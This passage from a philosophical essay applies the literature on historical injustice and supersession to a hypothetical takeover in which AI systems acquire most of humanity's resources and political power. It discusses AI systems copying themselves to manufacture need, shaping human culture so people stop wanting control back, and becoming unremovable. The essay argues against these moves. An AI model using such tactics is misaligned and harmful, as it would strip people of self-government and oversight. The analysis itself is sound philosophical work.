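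It may also turn out that nobody in particular did anything wrong. The AI systems might still owe compensation, as some philosophers think that people can owe it for a wrong they didn't commit, because of how they are related to its lasting effects. Butt (2024) calls such views "expansion" accounts. But these accounts still assume that somebody committed an injustice, and version B might not contain one.

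### A claim to return, or to fair treatment now

According to theories of structural injustice, an injustice can occur without a wrongdoer. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when a developer buys the building. She can't find an affordable flat near her job, and she can't pay the deposit on the one she finds further away. The landlords and agents she deals with follow the rules, and some are kind to her, yet she faces homelessness. Young thinks this is an injustice, produced by many people acting within normal rules. In Young's view, everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they deserve blame.

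Version B fits this description well. But a structural injustice gives people a claim to better arrangements, not necessarily to what they used to have. Catherine Lu, who applies the approach to colonialism, argues that if past injustices no longer cause structural disadvantages, there is no special need for reparations between generations, except perhaps for forward-looking reasons such as reducing distrust. So if everyone in year forty had a fair share of resources and a real say in government, a structural theorist would have little reason to return particular units, even in version A. If people had no say, the remedy would be to give them one, so for self-government, fair treatment in the present could amount to much the same as restoration.

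Jeff Spinner-Halev's idea of enduring injustice gives the past more weight. An enduring injustice has roots in the past, but it matters morally because it has persisted and will probably continue. He also thinks citizens care less about past injustices than about present ones, and that attending to enduring injustices can partly correct this bias. On his view, people in year forty would have a strong complaint if they had been poor and powerless since year ten. The complaint would lapse if their situation became just, and their history would not then separately entitle them to the 90 units.

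Much of this literature is about wrongs whose perpetrators and victims have died. Garner (2024), in *A troubled inheritance*, notes that this makes it harder to say who owes what to whom. But after forty years, someone who was thirty when the transfers began would be seventy, and could say exactly what she lost and how. The AI systems that took it might still be running. In version A, she could ask for it back on her own behalf, as the victim of an ordinary theft would.

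The legal scholar Douglas Sanderson argues that Waldron fails to recognise that the injustices Indigenous peoples suffered are also "contemporary and on-going wrongs", according to the abstract reproduced in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"*. By the same reasoning, AI systems that kept people out of government in year forty would be doing wrong that year, whatever had happened in year one.

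This doesn't refute supersession, which is a claim about when a continuing injustice stops. If all that continues is the AI systems' possession of the 90 units, calling it an ongoing wrong assumes that no change of circumstances has made it just, which is the point in dispute. Sanderson's objection is much stronger where there are also new acts, such as another fraud or a law that takes away the vote. People in version B could make the same kind of complaint, because AI systems that shut them out of government in year forty would be wronging them then, even if every unit had changed hands fairly.

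## Would the needs of AI systems override humanity's claim to resources?

Waldron's case for supersession in New Zealand rests mainly on need, because the population has grown about twentyfold since 1840 and most people have nowhere else to go. He thinks there may have been a time when the colonists could reasonably have gone home, as he believes British colonists in Patagonia did when their settlement failed, but that time ended once millions of people had grown up depending on the country's land.

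This argument would work against humanity only if a population of AI systems were in a similar position. They would have to be AI claimants, meaning AI systems whose needs or interests count in their own right as a matter of justice. They would also have to depend on the units that people want back and be unable to live on anything else. Their case would be stronger if, like the raiders' children at the waterhole, they had taken no part in the original wrong.

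### Does anyone need the units?

If AI systems have no moral claims, they need electricity in roughly the way a car needs petrol, and withholding it would not wrong them. The same is true of all their other needs, so the argument from population fails, however many AI systems there are. Human needs could still delay a return of resources, as they would if no human knew how to run the power grid.

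Whether any AI system has a moral claim to resources, or ever will, is an open question. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) report considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status. They write that many popular accounts are consistent with some existing AI systems having a little consciousness and moral status. This is a cautious claim, since an account can be consistent with something without giving much reason to believe it. Their example of a very large model was GPT-3. Later models are far more capable, but greater capability doesn't by itself show that a system has interests.

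Moral status would not be enough to support the argument from need either. If a system's only interest were in avoiding suffering, people could respect that interest by switching the system off. The argument works only if systems have an interest in continuing to run, or in doing things that take a lot of energy and machinery.

If such systems existed, their claims could be very strong. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources, and "super-patients", whose interests matter more than a human's because their moral status is higher. The idea of super-patients is controversial, because some philosophers think that humans have full moral status and nothing could have more. Shulman and Bostrom therefore rely mostly on super-beneficiaries. Digital minds might think thousands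 of times faster than people, and so fit far more life into a year. They might also need much less energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

A utilitarian maximizing well-being would then give the digital minds almost everything. But Waldron's argument is about need, and minds this efficient need very little. Thirty billion of them would use only as much energy as 250 million people. Their efficiency gives them a good claim to spare resources, but it also makes it hard to see why they would need nine tenths of everything.

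Many moral theories also reject the utilitarian conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom note that these theories often treat giving away your own possessions as more than duty requires, and redistributing other people's as wrong. But this protects only rightful owners, and in year forty people and AI systems would disagree about who those were.

### Dividing the 100 units

The argument from need is stronger if AI claimants need far more resources than this. Suppose that in year forty there are 10 billion people and 30 billion AI claimants, and that each billion AI claimants needs one unit. As before, people control 10 units and AI systems control 90. The AI claimants need 30 of those 90 units, so the other 60 can be returned to people, leaving them with up to 70. This is partial supersession, and people could ask for more if the AI claimants' needs later shrank.

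Productivity matters as well as population. Waldron points out that European technology made New Zealand's land far more productive, and he counts this among the changes that make the old distribution outdated. But when land yields more, the same needs can be met with less of it. If each unit came to yield twice as much, the 30 billion AI claimants would need only 15 units, and people could hold as many as 85.

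If AI claimants instead need 95 units and people need 5, people get nothing back. They hold 10 units, twice what they need, so they owe the AI claimants 5 more. In version A, the victims of fraud or force would have to give up half of what they had left. This sounds outrageous, but it is hard to avoid for anyone who accepts Waldron's verdict on the waterholes, where G has to share with the people who raided it. Someone who rejects the conclusion needs to explain why G should share its water but people shouldn't share their units.

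If every person and AI claimant had a right to an equal share regardless of need, each billion would be due 2.5 units, or 25 for people and 75 for AI claimants. People would gain 15 units. They would be due these units as part of their present share, not as restitution, so it wouldn't matter whether they had lost them by fraud, sale or legislation. With the same 30 billion AI claimants, people would therefore have up to 70 units under one theory of justice and 25 under another.

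AI systems may not be entitled to choose whichever theory favours them. Reibold (2019), in *Why indigenous land rights have not been superseded*, argues that an appeal to equality has almost no force against Indigenous land claims at present. Waldron's condition of an honest attempt at justice isn't met, because states show no sign of trying to equalise everyone's wealth. They can't fairly cite equality to keep Indigenous land while letting rich landowners and companies keep theirs. The same objection would apply to AI systems if a few of them controlled most of the 90 units while billions of others had very little. They could not resist humanity's claim by appealing to equal shares, and would have to appeal to need instead, which protects only 30 units.

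Reibold adds that under an egalitarian theory, past ownership can still affect which land a group receives, but not how much. So people might be entitled to have their 25 units include the farms and cities where they lived, not just machinery of equal value elsewhere.

### Could AI claimants wait, or live elsewhere?

Unlike the groups at the waterholes, AI systems could perhaps wait out a shortage. If people can store a system for ten years and restart it unharmed, its need for energy during those years is much less urgent than thirst. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems, so that society can deal with safety first and later give the systems whatever benefits it owes them. People might use the same method to recover units sooner. They could also run AI claimants in turns. If a third of the 30 billion ran at any one time, the claimants would need 10 units instead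 of 30, and people could hold up to 90.

Pausing might not be harmless. Someone who slept through two years out of every three would miss much of what happened to her friends, even if she was awake for as many years in total. A pause with no restart date seems a lot like death. Shulman and Bostrom also think that digital minds might have an especially strong claim to more life if they could live very long but are usually deleted young. Storage therefore weakens the argument from need only if AI claimants can count on someone to restart them, and people who had recently lost control of the world to AI systems might delay doing so.

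AI claimants might also be able to move. Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind can survive transfer from one computer to another, and that the transfer need not be objectionable if the mind consents. They point out that the overwhelming majority of the solar system's resources lie in space. AI systems don't need air or farmland, so they might be able to live where people can't.

For Waldron, the question is whether moving is practicable, which would depend on the cost. He describes the Israeli settlers in the Occupied Territories as looking to expand their options, and AI claimants who could move into orbit cheaply would be in a similar position. If AI systems need 30 units and hold 90, the other 60 only expand their options, wherever they live.

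### Making claimants to keep the units

Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could double in number every year or faster, since copying software is easy and new hardware can pay for itself through the work that the copies do. At one doubling a year, a population of AI systems would grow twentyfold in less than four and a half years, while New Zealand's population took about 160 years to grow that much. If nothing stopped this growth, wages might fall to the bare cost of running a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom say that claims to public support would then be "effectively insatiable".

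Suppose AI systems expect people to ask for their units back, and copy themselves until there are 90 billion AI claimants instead of 30 billion. They would then need all 90 units they hold, leaving nothing to return. Dividing the units equally wouldn't help people either, because 10 billion people among 100 billion claimants would be due 10 units, which they already have. The division that fraud produced would therefore be just under two quite different theories of justice. If the AI population doubled every year, it would reach 90 billion in less than two years.

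Waldron's stranded children are close to this case, since a wrong helped create their need too. He accepts, as a distressing implication of his view, that a successful campaign of ethnic cleansing can change a territory's population in ways that justice must respond to, though he insists that people should block such campaigns and punish those responsible. So he can hardly ignore 60 billion minds just because someone made them for a bad reason. They didn't choose to exist, any more than the children chose to be born beside G's waterhole.

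But the children's need justifies giving them water, not putting their parents in charge of the waterhole. If people took back all 90 units and used them to support the copies, the copies' needs would no longer be a reason to object, and the systems that made the copies would have lost the units they were trying to keep. Creating copies that need resources helps the systems keep those resources only if nobody else can or would meet the copies' needs.

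The copies' needs also don't give anyone a right to make more of them. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes, societies would restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to cover each child's needs. If people could clone themselves to win elections, the law might make them share their voting power with the clones. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might also limit the political power of illegally mass-produced minds, even if those minds had the same moral status as anyone else, to make the crime less attractive.

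Treating energy the same way as votes is harder to justify, because cutting the energy supply of 60 billion blameless minds would punish them for what their makers did. A bond avoids this problem, but only if somebody demands it before the copying starts.

The number of claimants may also be smaller than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If copies are the same person, 60 billion newly made ones might not add 60 billion claims. People probably couldn't rely on this argument for long, because the copies would soon have different experiences, making it harder to deny that they were different individuals.

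Any rule that counts heads or adds up needs is open to this kind of manipulation, but a fixed share isn't. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They favour making the third policy, a compromise, more likely. A utilitarian would think it almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary people might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because advanced AI could make the total so vast. They later suggested several minimum shares for humanity, including one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person and, more ambitiously, control of about 10% of all accessible resources and wealth.

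People in the 100-unit example may still have grounds for complaint even though they already hold 10%, because these proposals are about sharing a much richer future. Bostrom and Shulman also put theirs forward very tentatively. With only 100 units in the world, 0.01% is a hundredth of a unit, and most people would starve. That percentage would match what humanity started with only if total resources had grown ten-thousandfold. The proposals also don't address what people should get back if someone has already taken most of what they had.

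### Using without owning

Even if AI claimants need 30 units, Julio Montero's distinction between using a thing and owning it suggests that they could use the units without owning them. His main example is the Qom, an Indigenous people in Argentina. He thinks Argentina should respect the rights that Indigenous peoples held before colonisation, provided that everyone there receives a minimum of justice, which includes having their basic needs met.

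The distinction between use and ownership makes a large difference to the 100-unit example. AI claimants could use the energy and hardware they need without controlling them, just as most people today depend on a power grid they don't control. If people reliably supplied what the AI claimants needed, people could control all 100 units even when those needs came to 95. The earlier conclusion that nothing goes back would then apply to what the units produce, but not to control over them. People would own an economy that mostly served the AI claimants, but whenever the claimants' needs fell, the surplus would go to people without further argument.

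Waldron thinks it would now be catastrophically unjust to drive the descendants of Jewish settlers out of Israel, but he treats the Palestinian refugees' right to return as a separate question, because it isn't clear that the refugees could return only if the settlers' descendants left. Similarly, a duty to keep AI claimants running would not automatically be a reason to deny people control of the economy.

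Reibold applies this idea to land in detail, treating ownership as a bundle of rights to use, control, benefit from and access a thing. Some of these rights can be returned without the others. Settlers' descendants may need to stay in their homes, for instance, but a rich landlord doesn't need to keep the rent. Indigenous owners could collect it instead, as long as the tenants could afford to pay. Farmland could be returned on condition that it continued to feed the country, and undeveloped land could be returned outright. By the same reasoning, AI claimants who had nothing left after meeting their needs would owe people no rent, but those with profitable work could pay.

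AI claimants might answer that they can't rely on people to keep the power on. This reasonable worry supports giving them an enforceable right to electricity, and perhaps some say in how the grid is run. But people would have the same worry if AI systems ran the farms, and they too could live without control so long as someone reliably fed them. Need therefore doesn't settle who should be in charge, and the history of ownership is an obvious way to decide. That history favours people in version A, where they never gave up their title, and probably in version C, where legislatures gave it away for them. In version B people sold their units, so Montero's distinction would do little for them.

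Waldron denies that newcomers must always accept a discount on their rights, and he has a strong case where bare need is concerned. Cutting the AI claimants' 30 units by a tenth would leave 3 billion of them with nothing to live on, because of something they may not have done. But if they held an equal share of 75 units, the same cut would leave them with 67.5, more than twice what they need. It's much less clear that they could complain about that, at least if the units taken from them went to people who had lost their own by fraud.

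## Would the claim weaken as people grew used to the loss?

Waldron has a second argument for supersession, which doesn't depend on anyone's needs. Property matters partly because people build their lives around it. A farmer plans her year around her fields and expects to grow old there. If someone takes them, she has to find another way to live, and after thirty years she has built her life around something else. Meanwhile, the people who took the land have been planting it and raising children on it. Waldron thinks that as her attachment fades and theirs grows, the change may supersede the injustice.

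Growing used to the loss could weaken humanity's claim more than the argument from need did. When 30 billion AI claimants needed 30 of the 90 units, the other 60 could still go back to people, but people might grow used to losing all 90.

### Custom and the wedding ring

The psychology comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed that people grow fond of what they have long used and prefer it to better things they know less well. But he wrote that we "can easily live without possessions, which we never have enjoy'd". This observation is separate from his theory that property began as a truce over whatever each side could defend.

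People's fondness for things doesn't settle who ought to have them, so Waldron turns to theories in the tradition of John Locke, on which people who work on a thing put something of themselves into it and so gain a moral claim to it. These theories are most convincing about the first person to occupy a piece of land, who doesn't deprive anyone else of land they are attached to. Waldron argues that attachment must also count for something when the occupier has driven someone out, because otherwise it could add nothing to the first occupier's claim either. That doesn't follow, because attachment could work like time spent waiting in a queue, which strengthens the claim of someone who joined at the back but not of someone who pushed in.

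In *Property and Personhood*, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin (1982) explains more fully why attachment might matter. She distinguishes personal property, which is bound up with who someone is, from fungible property, which the owner would swap for anything of equal value. Insurance money makes up for the loss of a wedding ring stolen from a jeweller, but perhaps no sum would if the ring were stolen from the person who wears it. Radin also suggests that people are partly made up of their plans and character. A woman who shows her generosity by giving away fruit from her orchard can no longer show it that way if she loses the orchard.

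Radin's distinction limits Waldron's argument. Most of the 90 units would be power stations, mines and data centres, which are more like the jeweller's stock than the ring. Few people feel attached to a share in an electricity company, so their claim to it doesn't rest on attachment and can't weaken as attachment fades. If a fraudster empties your savings account, he doesn't owe you less because you have learned to live cheaply. Waldron might reply that savings also matter because people make plans around them, and that you have since made other plans. But you made those plans because your money was gone, and getting it back would let you make better ones. Waldron's argument mainly weakens claims to particular things, such as a family's farm or a community's city.

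### People born after the transfer

In the 100-unit example, people lose their majority in the twenty-third year. Anyone younger than about thirty-five in year forty has therefore spent her whole adult life in a world where AI systems control most of the units. She never had the habit of control, so she can't lose it. Her home and job may depend on services that AI systems run, and she may be as attached to the present arrangement as any AI system is. People would then hold some of the new attachments that count against restoration.

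The law could strengthen the current holders' expectations. Waldron, following Jeremy Bentham, argues that people suffer when their expectations are disappointed, and that expectations about property come from the law. A state that wrongly protects a possession for long enough may therefore have to keep protecting it. Loewe, in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, thinks Waldron gives this too little weight, because citizens' legitimate expectations, once the state has sanctioned them, are moral demands that rectification can't ignore. In version C, a family that bought its home under the new laws could make a good argument from this, but AI systems that had helped write those laws would have a much weaker one.

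Young people might still inherit an attachment. Waldron himself wrote in 1992 that religious and cultural traditions are resilient, and that lost lands may be as central to a way of life after a century as on the day they were taken. Sanderson quotes this passage in *Against Supersession*, where he denies that a people's intimate relationship with a place disappears because other people divide it into plots and own them. Meyer (2004), in *Historical Injustice and the Right of Return*, holds that the loss of their homeland remains highly important to Palestinian refugees' identity and that the injustice has not been superseded. A child could inherit such a bond with a valley or a city, but it is hard to imagine anyone inheriting one with nine tenths of the world's machinery.

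People may not need to remember having control to have a claim to it. In *Structural Injustice and the Place of Attachment*, the political theorist Lea Ypi asks why a past relationship with something should count for more than a hope of having it. If attachment matters because people should be free to plan their own lives, then plans for things they have never had should matter too. Ypi imagines Somali immigrants who have always dreamt of living near rocks that are sacred to the Kunapa, an Aboriginal people in northern Australia. If both groups suffer equally grave injustice, and access to the rocks would help remedy it, she sees no strong reason to give the Kunapa priority. By the same reasoning, a twenty-year-old who wants a share of control would have as good a claim as a seventy-year-old who remembers having one.

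### Attachments that someone designed

AI systems might also build their plans around the 90 units. This matters to justice only if AI systems can have claims of their own, and a system's statement that it would miss a power station may only reflect its training. But if the attachment is real, the fact that designers put it there doesn't obviously disqualify it. Evolution presumably had a large part in shaping parents' love for their children, and nobody discounts that love for this reason.

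What the system is attached to matters more. Radin gives no special protection to attachments that are unhealthy by moral consensus. One of her examples is a caricature of a capitalist who can't express her nature without controlling a vast quantity of things and other people. An AI system that needed 90 units to carry out its life's plan would be in much the same position. A system that had looked after one forest for forty years would have a better claim, though only to that forest.

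If engineers can give an AI system an attachment, they may also be able to remove it painlessly, and people could suggest that the systems have this done before returning the units. The systems might reasonably object that this would change who they are, but people could make much the same objection to anyone who assured them that they would get used to their loss.

Waldron's argument doesn't require anyone to have died, since he describes something taken from "me" decades ago. But it is easier to accept in real land disputes, where the present holders are usually descendants who took nothing. In version A, a system that gained its units by fraud and was still running in year forty would be appealing to its own attachment to what it stole. Waldron seems committed to giving this attachment some weight, though few people would give much weight to a thief's attachment to a stolen car. If people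 lived for centuries too, more of them would remember controlling the units, but they would also have had longer to build other lives, so their survival alone wouldn't preserve the claim.

### Coping with a loss

People adapt to a loss because they have to. Philosophers call preferences that shrink in this way "adaptive preferences", as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. It seems unfair to treat a victim's claim as weaker because she has learned to cope with the wrong done to her.

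Waldron accepts that this conclusion may seem harsh, but says we can't pretend that something still plays a part in its owner's life when it doesn't. He already allows the effects of an injustice to help supersede it, as with the stranded children at the waterhole. But the children's thirst gives them a claim to the water, whereas a victim's resignation doesn't give anyone else a claim to anything.

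Suppose a thief steals a violin, and its owner gives up performing and becomes a teacher. Twenty years later she hardly thinks about it. If the police find the violin in the thief's vault, it should clearly go back to her. The case is harder if an innocent buyer's daughter has played it since childhood. The owner's indifference is then a reason to let the daughter keep it, but only because the daughter is attached to it. Likewise, if people had adapted to losing the 90 units, that would do little to justify AI systems in keeping them, unless someone on the other side had an attachment worth protecting.

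### Keeping an attachment alive

If attachment can preserve a claim, claimants have a reason to maintain their attachment. Waldron says that Palestinian leaders have done all they could to maintain the refugees' attachment to their land, including making it difficult for many to build new lives outside the camps. He doesn't think that deliberately maintaining the attachment makes it count for less. But he denies that demanding to return is enough. Over the years, organising one's life around recovering something becomes different from being attached to a thing one uses every day. He asks what place the expectation of living there again actually has in the refugees' lives, but leaves the question open.

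This test counts against anyone whose property has been taken, because the attachment Waldron finds most convincing comes from using a thing, and people can't go on using what someone else is keeping from them. It also counts against people who do well after the loss. Suppose two families lose identical farms to the same fraud. One waits in a camp for thirty years, while the other opens a shop and prospers. The first family may need the land more, but it would be strange if the second family's success had weakened its claim.

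If the strength of a claim depended on attachment, a town that kept a few farms and power plants running by hand would have a stronger claim than one that accepted a comfortable income from AI-run industries, even if both had lost their units in the same way. This makes attachment seem a poor measure of what either town is owed.

### A say over the future

Ypi goes further and denies that attachment gives anyone a special claim. She compares Inuit seal-hunters with English fox-hunters. Both groups see hunting as central to their way of life, yet many people who support a ban on fox-hunting also support the Inuit exemption from the European ban on seal products. Attachment can't explain this, because both groups have it. Ypi thinks the explanation is each group's relations with other people. The Inuit live with the effects of a long history of oppression, whereas the English upper classes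 made rules and imposed them on others.

This seems too strong for some personal property, since a widow's claim to her wedding ring surely depends partly on what it means to her. It is much more convincing for political power. Before British women won the vote, some of them campaigned against it. Their opposition didn't show that they, let alone other women, had no right to vote. Likewise, people in year forty who had no say in how AI systems ran their societies could be owed one even if they didn't miss it. Fading attachment therefore gives almost no reason to think that a claim to self-government has lapsed.

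Ypi's view would not help people who merely missed being in charge, any more than it helps aristocrats who miss their estates.

### When AI systems shape what people accept

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people would not notice losing control over their culture, because they judge it by values it gave them. If AI systems took over most of culture, including the roles of the friends, teachers and therapists who help people work out what they care about, people might experience a loss of influence merely as a change in what they wanted. Elections, boycotts and public consultations would not catch this, because they work only if people notice that something is wrong.

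Sahoo offers little evidence that this has begun. His main illustration is "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. The episode suggests how AI output can feed back into AI systems, since conversations with Sydney appeared in news articles and social media posts that could then become training data for later models. But people noticed Sydney within weeks, so it is a poor example of a change that keeps people from noticing it. Human cultures have also taught people to accept slavery and caste without AI, so an opinion can't be worthless merely because AI systems shaped it.

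It matters more whether whoever shapes people's tastes stands to gain. Ypi describes a bully, Victor, who has dominated his neighbour Nora for years and then reforms. Nora wants to plant flowers on their shared allotment, but Victor advises her to join him in growing vegetables. This would make her better off, but only because he has shaped the whole neighbourhood's tastes to match his own. Ypi thinks he is still dominating her, though more subtly, even if he means well.

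AI systems would be in Victor's position if they held the 90 units and supplied the news, entertainment and companionship through which people learned not to want the units back. They could hardly cite people's contentment as a reason to keep them. A creditor who forgets a loan because the borrower hypnotised her is still owed the money. Waldron is willing to count attachments that a group deliberately maintains, but this doesn't commit him to counting indifference that the other side deliberately produced.

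AI influence would also make Radin's test less reliable, because she uses moral consensus to tell healthy attachments from unhealthy ones. In a culture made mostly by AI systems, the consensus might be that AI control over people was healthy and that people's desire to regain control was a kind of fetish.

People who had tried the alternative would be better judges. Suppose the people of a region took back their share of the units for ten years, ran their own schools and newspapers, and learned how AI systems had influenced their opinions. If they then voted to return the units, the vote would be much better evidence of what they wanted than the contentment of people who had never known anything else.

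### Claims that people stop making

A tenant may stop asking for her deposit because the landlord never answers, she is afraid of him, or she has forgotten it. He still owes her the money in all three cases. People in year forty might stop asking for the 90 units for the same reasons, and their silence would not invalidate the claim.

On Waldron's account, a claim may also lapse while people are still pressing it, if the thing they want no longer has any place in their lives. So neither protest nor silence settles whether a claim is valid, though either may be evidence of how much people still care.

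The tenant could also tell the landlord to keep the deposit, which would end her claim if she knew what she was giving up and was free to refuse. But she can give up only her own money. If 9 billion of the 10 billion people alive in year forty freely gave up their claims to the units, the other billion would still have theirs.

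## Could humanity's claim to govern itself lapse too?

Humanity's claim to self-government could survive even if need and fading attachment defeated most of its claim to the 90 units. But in *Supersession and Sovereignty*, a lecture he gave in 2006 and published in 2013, Waldron makes another argument, about what governments are able to do, that threatens the claim to self-government more directly.

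### A job that only AI systems can do

People expect far more of a state now than they did in the nineteenth century. In *The Half-Life of Treaties*, Waldron (2006) describes how New Zealand's government took on more responsibility for the economy, the environment and welfare, which he thinks required a fairly uniform authority over the whole country. He would resist returning sovereignty to a displaced Indigenous government that could not perform these newer functions today, even if a colonial regime had wrongly taken that sovereignty in the 1800s.

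Suppose that by year forty only AI systems can run the power grids, the courts and national defence. The last human judges have retired, and no human officer knows how the weapons work. If AI systems stepped aside all at once, trials would stop and countries would be undefended. This counts against an immediate handover, whether or not AI systems have moral claims. The lack of expertise would also be more serious than what most Indigenous peoples face, because an Indigenous nation that lacks engineers can hire some, but in year forty there might be nobody to hire except AI systems.

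Waldron says the argument would not have justified the original seizure, even if the colonists' government could already do much more than the one it displaced. Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore ask why a gap in competence should now be a reason not to give power back if it was no reason to take it.

Waldron could answer that people have come to depend on the services. A surgeon who operates on a patient without her consent does wrong, however skilled he is. Once he has opened her up, though, he shouldn't just leave, because someone now has to finish the operation. This seems a good answer, but it justifies much less than Waldron wants. The surgeon may finish the operation or hand over to a colleague, but he doesn't become her doctor for life. Likewise, AI systems might have to keep the courts open while people trained new judges, and humanity's claim would be dormant until then.

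People might not have to wait, because governing a country is different from running its services. Few voters anywhere could operate a power station. Iceland has no army and relies on its allies for defence, and several independent Caribbean countries send their final appeals to a court in London. These countries still govern themselves, because their citizens can choose what they want done and replace officials who don't do it. People in year forty could similarly take back the authority to decide while AI systems went on doing most of the work.

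This fails if people can't tell whether AI systems are doing what they asked. A parliament that votes on a defence plan it doesn't understand, on the advice of the system that wrote it, has formal authority but little real control. Waldron has a similar worry about Māori tribes. Many Māori now live in cities and look to the state, or to newer urban Māori organisations, for the support that tribes gave their members in 1840. He warns that a group can keep its name and ceremonies while losing the functions that once gave it authority, and he doubts that rights it held as a government should automatically pass to it today. By this reasoning, a parliament that had spent thirty years approving whatever AI systems proposed might be the wrong body to put back in charge. But people could elect a new parliament, so this only affects who should receive the power.

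Another important difference from New Zealand is that Māori citizens can vote, whereas people in year forty might have no say at all. When Waldron opposes a return to chiefly rule, he isn't proposing to leave Māori without a say. He thinks sovereignty should belong to everyone who lives in a territory, not to one ethnic group within it. If no AI systems had moral claims, everyone with a claim to a say would be human, and Waldron's principle would put people in charge.

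If 30 billion AI claimants and 10 billion people each had one vote, people would have a quarter of the votes, and the AI claimants could outvote them on everything. Meyer and Waligore suggest that fair terms for sharing a territory may depend partly on how the groups came to live side by side, which leaves room for treaties and shared sovereignty. In version A, people could use this to argue for exclusive authority over their own towns and schools.

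### Who decides what a government is for?

Suppose human courts used to take six months to decide an ordinary case, and AI courts take a minute. If people could reopen their courts and decide cases in six months again, they would be competent to govern by the standard from before AI courts, but not by the expectations of people who had grown up with them. If the standard rose whenever AI systems improved, people might never meet it, however well they governed.

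The philosopher Esme Murdock objects that Waldron assumes the existing settler state's functions are the appropriate ones. She argues that many American institutions don't work for Indigenous and Black people, and that some grew out of institutions founded to oppress them. Her example is policing, which she traces to slave patrols. She also thinks that talk of superseded sovereignty treats Indigenous nations as part of a past that can't be recovered, even though the injustice against them continues.

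Waldron accepts in his 2022 reply that continuing injustice may leave a regime unable to function adequately. He says this helps determine whether supersession has occurred but doesn't refute the thesis. He is right about the logic, but the concession matters in practice because establishing that a government is competent requires asking how it treats the people who say it wronged them, as well as what services it provides.

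People commonly expect to be able to vote out the leaders of a modern state. AI systems that supplied power reliably and decided every court case correctly would fail to meet this expectation if nobody could remove them, while a human government that had blackouts and lost an election over them would meet it. So it is far from obvious that AI systems would be the more competent government, even if they were better at everything except answering to people.

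Giving people the vote might not be enough either. According to a blogpost from the Socio-Legal Studies Association, the legacy of colonialism means that democracy and the rule of law don't make settler states' rule over Indigenous communities legitimate. This seems too strong if it means that nothing a state does now could make its rule legitimate. But it is reasonable to expect a government that began in fraud to do more than hold elections. It might have to negotiate new terms with the people it defrauded, for instance.

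Christie's complaint that theorists use one tradition's standards to decide which changes matter goes further than Murdock's, because it applies to the whole discussion. He thinks Western theories tend to start from individual choice and flourishing, while Indigenous ones tend to start from people's responsibilities to each other and to the rest of the natural world. A theorist who starts from the Western ideas may never notice a loss that is obvious from the Indigenous ones. Christie therefore declines to argue about supersession on Waldron's terms. Waldron concedes that Indigenous understandings of people's ties to land should supplement his own thin account, but he hasn't given up the argument.

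People would be in Christie's position if AI systems judged governments only by their speed, accuracy and predictability. That standard might be logically consistent and still give no weight to people's wish to make their own decisions, including bad ones. People would lose if they tried to show that they could match AI systems on speed, so they would do better to reject the standard.

But rejecting one test leaves open what should replace it. If AI claimants existed, they could object to a purely human idea of justice for the same reason that Christie objects to a purely Western one, so neither side could fairly write the standard alone. In version A, people would have a good case for going first, since AI systems would otherwise use power they had gained by fraud to decide whether the fraud still mattered.

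### Too weak to have rights

Waldron's list of changes that might supersede an injustice includes a shift in the balance of forces. The idea comes from Hume's account of how property began. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observes that human beings have many needs and few natural means of satisfying them. They do better in society, but only if they can stop snatching one another's possessions. So each person leaves the others' possessions alone as long as they do the same for him, without anyone having to promise anything. Hume compares this to two men rowing a boat, who pull together because neither gets anywhere otherwise.

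This arrangement gives the strong a reason to leave other people's goods alone only if those people can retaliate or have something to offer. Hume accepts this consequence in *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak, in body and mind, that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks we should treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing against our will. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he writes. *Hume on Resentment* explains this as a further condition on justice, that people owe it only to members of a society of rough equals, where equality means being able to make others feel one's resentment.

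In year forty, people could be the weak creatures. If they could no longer strike, fight or withhold anything that AI systems wanted, then on Hume's account they would have no right to govern themselves, to the 90 units, or even to their remaining 10 units. AI systems might look after them kindly, as a good owner looks after a dog. Even so, their position would be much worse than G's in the waterhole cases, where G at least keeps a share of the water.

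On this argument, humans would lose their claim to govern themselves only if they were very weak. People who could still cut the power lines to data centres could retaliate against AI systems, at least a little. But it is odd for humanity's rights to depend on how much damage it could do.

If one of two castaways on an island steals the other's food, he wrongs him. But if he first cripples the other man so badly that he can never retaliate, the theft is no longer unjust on Hume's account. Hume could still condemn it as cruel, but it is hard to believe that the thief acquires a right to the food by doing something even worse. Hume mentions European settlers, whose superiority over the American Indians tempted them to throw off "all restraints of justice". He implies that the settlers were wrong to think the Indians so powerless. Most people would say that the settlers' conduct would have been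 unjust even if the Indians had been that powerless.

Hume's account also conflicts with Waldron's argument from need. The raiders' infant children can't make anyone feel their resentment, yet Waldron says that G must share its water with them. AI systems would therefore have to choose between the two arguments. If they dismissed humanity's claims in year forty because people were weak, they would have to accept that people owed nothing to any AI claimants in year zero, when people controlled everything.

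Hume may be more convincing about why people follow property rules than about when they ought to. Read as an explanation of behavior, his account gives good reason to fear that AI systems would ignore a powerless humanity's claims, but no reason to think those claims would be invalid.

### Agreements that go out of date

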